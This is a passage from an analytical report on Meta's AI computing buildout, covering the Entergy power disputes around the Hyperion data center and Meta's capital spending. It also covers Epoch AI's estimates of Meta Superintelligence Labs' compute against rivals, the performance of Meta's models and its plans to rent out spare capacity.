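A separate dispute concerns Cottonwood, an aging gas plant in Texas that Entergy wants to buy and upgrade for close to $1.8 billion. A consultant to the commission concluded that Entergy needs the plant mainly because of Meta's data center. He estimated that the purchase would add $8 to $13 a month to the average bill, according to News From The States. KPEL reports that Meta's payments would not cover the purchase because Entergy classifies the plant as serving all customers.

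Entergy (2026) replied in June that no single customer was driving the purchase. It cited a plan it had presented in May 2023, well before Meta's announcement, that forecast a shortage from 2027. That shows Entergy would have needed some new power anyway, but not how much of today's shortage is due to Meta.

Cottonwood alone could cancel out the savings on a typical household bill. Entergy's promised savings of $2.65 billion, spread equally over 1.1 million customers and 20 years, come to about $10 a month per customer. Households would probably get less, since industrial customers use much more electricity.

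### The fight over the December vote

The second package is the first to use the commission's fast-track procedure for large customers. Arbaje objects that the procedure frees Entergy from having to prove that it chose the cheapest option. The commission's position, in the transcript of its *Undocketed Technical Conference* (2026), is that utilities still have to justify their plans in a review that can take eight months.

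That review has had little information about Hyperion itself. When the opponents asked for proof of Meta's job and power figures, Entergy could only cite Meta. In July an administrative law judge ordered Meta to hand over documents, according to Straight Arrow News. Its article, *Meta fights order to disclose job, power figures*, quotes one critic who doubts that all the plants are "even needed". The commission overturned the order 3–1 in August (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*), and the opponents appealed to a state court in Baton Rouge (Arbaje, 2026, *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta*). The documents would also be the best public evidence of how much computing Meta intends to install.

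The commission's independence has also come into question. The day before the August vote, Hawkins reported in *Tracked changes* (2026) that Entergy's Larry Hand had twice written or suggested changes to commissioners' motions. On 2 December, Hawkins reported in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (2026) that opponents want a court to stop the vote because they believe the commission adopted the fast track without telling the public.

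### Meta's other energy deals

Meta doesn't have enough grid power at New Albany, so it is turning to on-site generation. The pipeline company Williams is building two gas plants there, with a combined capacity of 400 megawatts, to supply Meta directly. Williams planned to start them in the second half of 2026.

Meta's nuclear contracts are larger, but much of the capacity does not exist yet. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton reactor in Illinois from Constellation, and in January 2026 it announced agreements with Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo.

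| Type of supply | Deal | Capacity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reactors | Constellation: Clinton | 1,121 MW | from June 2027 |
| Existing reactors | Vistra: Perry and Davis-Besse, Ohio | 2,176 MW | from late 2026 |
| Uprates (more output from existing reactors) | Vistra: three plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania | 433 MW | complete by 2034 |
| Reactors not yet built | Oklo: Pike County, Ohio | 1,200 MW | first phase as early as 2030, all by 2034 |
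| Reactors not yet built | TerraPower: up to eight reactors | 2,800 MW | first two as early as 2032, all by 2035 |

The January deals total 6.6 GW, of which 4 GW would come from unbuilt reactors. The TerraPower commitment is firm only for the first two reactors, which total 690 MW. The existing reactors already supply the grid, so buying their output helps keep them open but adds no electricity beyond the uprates and a further 30 MW planned at Clinton. None of these plants will directly power Hyperion, which depends on Entergy.

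### Richland Parish

About 20,000 people live in the parish, one of the poorest in Louisiana. According to the 2024 announcement, the project would create at least 500 permanent jobs and more than 1,000 indirect ones, and employ 5,000 construction workers at the peak. In October 2025 Meta reported thousands of workers on site but still estimated "over 500" permanent jobs, although the cost had nearly tripled. At $50 billion, 500 permanent jobs would be $100 million of investment per job.

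Louisiana gave up tax revenue to attract the project. A 2024 state law exempts large data centers from sales tax on their equipment for 20 years. At the state's 5% rate, the exemption saves $500 million on every $10 billion of servers, and Hyperion would need many times $10 billion worth of hardware.

Stan reports that local teachers are receiving bonuses of $50,000 and that the boom has priced other families out of their homes. The second power package includes $120 million, counting matching funds, to help people who struggle with their electricity bills, and $140 million to improve energy efficiency for Entergy's customers across the state.

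## Spending, share of frontier computing and competition

Meta spent $72 billion in 2025 on capital expenditure, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, and expects to spend nearly twice as much in 2026. The totals below include principal payments on finance leases, which work much like buying with a loan. The figures for 2022 to 2025 come from Meta's annual results.

| Year | Capital expenditure |
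|---|---|
| 2022 | $32.0 billion |
| 2023 | $28.1 billion |
| 2024 | $39.2 billion |
| 2025 | $72.2 billion |
| 2026 | $135 to $145 billion (guidance, October 2026) |
| 2027 | no range given as of October 2026 |

Meta is still working on its 2027 budget and has said only that substantial investment will continue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). In *Meta Compute* (2026), SemiAnalysis analysts Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart expect the 2027 figure to be "shockingly high".

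In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's capital expenditure was $34.9 billion, 80% more than a year earlier, while its operations brought in about $32.8 billion. That left free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) at minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier, according to Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). It was Meta's first quarter of negative free cash flow since 2012, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *自由现金流转负，Meta仍继续押注AI，市场为何没有选择抛售？* (2026), even though Meta spent about $6 billion less than analysts expected.

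Meta can easily cover a gap of that size. It had $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, but also $84 billion of debt. It plans to pay for AI with operating cash, bonds, partnerships and new shares, according to 东方财富网's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元 计划通过股权融资等方式支持AI投资* (2026). A new class of non-voting shares, due in January 2027, would let Meta raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

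Other companies are also spending more. Gerut cites Melissa Otto, an S&P Global analyst, who put spending on technology infrastructure at $404 billion in 2025 and expected $790 billion in 2026. Although Meta is nearly doubling its budget, its share of the total would be about 18% in both years.

### Why spending is not a chip count

Meta's capital expenditure includes land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary web servers as well as AI chips. It excludes computing that Meta rents from cloud companies, and most of the cost of Hyperion's buildings, which outside investors financed.

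In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, including recommender systems, and not to generative AI. This leaves uncertain how much of its AI spending, and so how many of its chips, went to generative AI, as an example from Epoch AI shows. Suppose the core business received 51% of capital expenditure and generative AI received 49%. If 70% of capital expenditure went to AI, generative AI's 49% would be 70% of the AI spending, and recommenders would account for the rest. If all capital expenditure went to AI, generative AI's share would be only 49%. The core business could also have received far more than 51%, which would make generative AI's share smaller.

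### Epoch AI's estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs

In September 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of the computing available to Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) at the end of 2025. The estimate starts from chip sales, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), and narrows them down in stages.

| Step | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned | 1.84 million H100e | 1.42 to 2.37 million |
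| AMD chips owned | 0.46 million H100e | 0.34 to 0.61 million |
| All chips owned | 2.31 million H100e | 1.87 to 2.84 million |
| Share running | 74% | 62% to 91% |
| Chips running | 1.72 million H100e | 1.31 to 2.29 million |
| MSL's share of running chips | 52% | 33% to 81% |
| MSL's part of Meta's own chips | 0.89 million H100e | 0.53 to 1.52 million |
| Rented chips, all counted as MSL's | 0.09 million H100e | 0 to 0.28 million |
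| Total for MSL | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61 to 1.64 million |

Each central estimate is the median of many simulated outcomes, so the rows don't add or multiply exactly. The share running reflects a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between a chip's sale and its first job. For rented chips, Epoch AI divides Meta's probable spending by a typical price:

$1.06 billion a year ÷ ($1.34 per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours) ≈ 90,000 H100e

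The split between MSL and recommender systems is the weakest input. With the other inputs at their central values, raising MSL's share from 33% to 81% raises the total from about 0.66 million to 1.48 million H100e, which covers most of the final interval. Meta does not publish the split, so Epoch AI relied on remarks on a mid-2025 podcast that 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs served recommenders, and on SemiAnalysis' view that about half of the computing added in 2025 went to MSL. Epoch AI calls its range "pretty rough".

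MSL also does basic research, so even a perfect figure for the division would overstate the computing behind Meta's frontier models.

### Meta and its rivals at the end of 2025

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million | OpenAI's disclosure that it used 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chip stock and an estimated internal split |
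| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84 to 1.72 million | an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 GW |
| MSL | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chip stock and an estimated internal split |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million H100e | 0.59 to 0.79 million | company filings and satellite images |

MSL comes fourth, but its interval overlaps all the others. A rough calculation, which treats each estimate as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with independent errors, gives MSL about a 30% chance of having been ahead of Anthropic, 13% for Google DeepMind and 5% for OpenAI. MSL was very probably ahead of SpaceXAI. The order of the top two is also uncertain, with about a 40% chance that Google DeepMind had more than OpenAI.

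Meta as a whole ran about as much AI hardware as OpenAI used, 1.72 million H100e against 1.74 million. To match Anthropic, MSL would have needed about 64% of Meta's running chips, well within Epoch AI's range. To match OpenAI, it would have needed about 96%, leaving almost nothing for the recommendation systems that support Meta's advertising.

These totals include computing used for both research and serving users. About half of OpenAI's computing, or roughly 900,000 H100e, went to research and development. MSL had far fewer paying customers to serve, so it could have had about as much computing for research as OpenAI did.

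### Did Meta move ahead in 2026?

In July 2026, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis projected that Meta would have more AI computing than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and reserves the detailed numbers behind the projection for paying subscribers.

Meta's rivals OpenAI and Anthropic are both expanding their computing capacity fast. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. If its capacity also tripled, OpenAI would end the year with about 5.2 million H100 equivalents. Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of the Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2.

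Meta's budget is large enough to make the projection plausible. Going from 1.7 million running H100e to 5.2 million would take about 1.4 million GB200s, costing about $83 billion at the $60,000 per chip used earlier for Hyperion. Meta would still have to get them all running by December. If MSL, Meta's frontier lab, kept a 52% share, it would have only about 2.7 million H100e, half of OpenAI's total, so the projection could hold for Meta as a whole but not for the lab.

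Kan and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningful part of the total will serve recommenders and AI-generated advertisements, but say that MSL would have training capacity comparable to its rivals' even if only certain large sites were reserved for it. Besides Prometheus and Hyperion, Meta is building campuses of at least a gigawatt in El Paso, Iowa and Indiana. Meta leases the Iowa campus from a data center operator.

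An internal Meta memo that Reuters reported on in 2026 gives even higher figures of 7 GW of computing capacity, then 14 GW in 2027. These are hard to compare with Epoch AI's estimates. If all 7 GW were IT power for GB200s, Meta would have about 8.5 million H100e, nearly four times what it owned at the end of 2025. Buying the difference in one year would cost about $146 billion, more than Meta's entire 2026 capital budget. The 7 GW therefore probably includes ordinary servers, cooling or rented capacity, and MSL's share could be much smaller.

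Renting is growing quickly. In 2025 Meta reportedly signed cloud deals with four companies:

| Supplier | Reported value | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $20 billion (not officially confirmed) | unknown |
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion | through 2031 |
| Google | $10 billion | six years |
| Nebius | $3 billion | five years |

Epoch AI puts the full cost of these deals at $7 to $8 billion a year. At its price per H100e-hour, that sum would rent 600,000 to 680,000 H100e. This is around seven times its estimate for the end of 2025, when most of this capacity was not yet available. Ontiveros and colleagues count more than 5 GW of further contracts for cloud capacity and data center space in the first half of 2026. They say outside suppliers now provide most of the capacity Meta is adding.

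The total also depends on which chips are included. AMD supplied about 20% of the computing power Meta owned at the end of 2025. Epoch AI leaves out MTIA, Meta's own line of AI chips, because volumes were still low that year. Meta designed the first of these chips for recommender systems, so a large supply of them would free GPUs for MSL.

### What the computing has produced

Meta's models have been weaker than its hardware. Meta built its 100,000-GPU cluster for the Llama 4 family. Kan and colleagues call Llama 4's April 2025 release "disastrous" and say it led Zuckerberg to rebuild the whole AI organization. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, which they believe was mainly a way to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some of his staff.

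The rebuilt team released Muse Spark in April 2026. On most benchmarks it trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two open models from Chinese developers. Kan and colleagues describe Chinese labs as having too little computing power to reach the frontier, so Meta was behind companies with far less hardware. Kan and colleagues briefly tested an update, Muse Spark 1.1, in July and judged it roughly equal to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for general agent work, but they did not plan to use it themselves.

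Muse Wonder, which Meta trained on Prometheus, followed in October. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) called it "our first frontier model". The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 44 on its Intelligence Index in November 2026, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The score is for the standard version, not the larger Muse Wonder Full, so Meta's best model may be less than 21 points behind the leader. Even so, the gap suggests that computing power alone has not put Meta level with Anthropic, which probably had only slightly more of it at the end of 2025.

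### Money and chips, or people and organization?

Kan and colleagues nevertheless think Meta has the best chance of catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta earns far more from its existing business than either company, and Zuckerberg is willing to let free cash flow go negative. Google is rich too, but its cloud business competes with its AI lab for chips.

Their case also depends on data. Realistic tasks for reinforcement learning are expensive to write, and Meta has assigned about 3,000 engineers to this work full-time. For comparison, the data company Mercor logged 2.5 million hours of expert work in the second quarter of 2026, the equivalent of about 4,800 full-time workers. Meta has also started recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements, which can supply examples of real office work. After staff objected, Meta strengthened the privacy protections and let them pause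 the recording for 30 minutes.

Those who think people and organization limit Meta more than computing does can cite Llama 4 and Muse Spark, which disappointed even though Meta had plenty of chips. Some of the evidence comes from Kan and colleagues themselves, who reported that Meta hired three leaders of OpenAI's computing team in April and that one had left by July because of the culture in Meta's infrastructure group. They also described Meta as a big company with "lots of competing opinions and priorities", and did not expect it to catch up before the end of 2026 even if all went well.

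The old failures are weaker evidence about the new team, which took only six months to get from Muse Spark to Muse Wonder. But Meta changed its staff, data and hardware at about the same time, so Muse Wonder's improvement can't be credited to any one change. The Chinese models are more informative. They suggest that a lab can make considerable progress with less computing, and that Meta was using its own inefficiently in early 2026.

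### Does advertising justify the spending anyway?

Meta could profit from its chips even if it falls short of the AI frontier. In October 2025 Newsday quoted the analyst Debra Aho Williamson, who called the concern about Meta's spending warranted but said its 26% revenue growth proved that AI was working in its advertising products. A year later revenue had grown another 26%. Meta showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each.

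Some of the gains come from changes to the recommenders. One update to Instagram's short videos raised viewing time by more than 4%, according to a translation of the October earnings call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026). Ontiveros and colleagues believe Meta sees room to make its advertising recommenders more than ten times as complex.

Meta's revenue growth stayed at 26% in the third quarter, while capital expenditure rose 80%. Revenue was $13.4 billion higher than a year earlier, and capital expenditure was $15.5 billion higher. Operating profit rose only 11%, even excluding the cost of a $9.9 billion legal settlement. Chips last for several years, so one quarter's results can't show whether they will earn back their cost. Not all the revenue growth is due to AI, since Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, attributed the higher advertising prices partly to a better economy.

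The advertising argument also supports spending on recommenders more than it supports spending on frontier models. Zuckerberg responds that the two are merging, and Meta has begun testing Muse Wonder as a tool for improving its recommendation and advertising systems. In offline tests, Muse models analyzed posts better than the older systems and cost over 80% less per item processed. EconoTimes notes that Meta has not said whether those savings carry over to live use.

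### Renting out spare chips

If Meta builds more computing capacity than it needs, it could sell the excess. On 1 July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was planning a cloud business to do so, according to Stanciuc's *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (2026). Zuckerberg soon confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea and said it "makes sense" (The Next Web, 2026). The business would compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure*, 2026).

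The first customer could be Anthropic, a direct rival. In mid-July the New York Times reported talks on a two-year lease worth more than $10 billion, paid monthly, according to The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026). The talks were at an early stage, according to Constantin's *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (2026).

The price would determine how much capacity Meta gave up. SpaceX charges Google $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour if they are GB200s. At that rate, $5 billion a year would rent about 127,000 H100e. At the rate of $1.34 that Epoch AI uses for long contracts signed in 2025, it would rent 426,000, more than 40% of MSL's computing at the end of that year.

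Ontiveros and colleagues see such deals as insurance that lets Meta keep building even if MSL fails. Either side can end SpaceX's contract with Google at 90 days' notice, so a similar contract would let Meta take its chips back quickly. Kan and colleagues warn that a long lease without that right would signal weakening resolve and could be close to "a death sentence for MSL". A fixed two-year lease would be much closer to the long lease they describe than to SpaceX's contract.

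Apparently, no signed lease has been made public since July. On the October earnings call, Zuckerberg instead promoted a business platform that sells access to Muse models and a coding product. This also earns money from Meta's chips, but customers pay to use a Meta model, and Meta keeps control of the hardware.

It is also unclear how much capacity is spare. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's Muse personal agent in its first six weeks, but its high computing costs have so far held back a worldwide launch. Zuckerberg wants to make it ten times as efficient within a year, while building enough capacity for more than a billion users. Meta is also paying for other companies' AI models, and Li listed those fees and rented cloud capacity among the reasons Meta's costs had risen.
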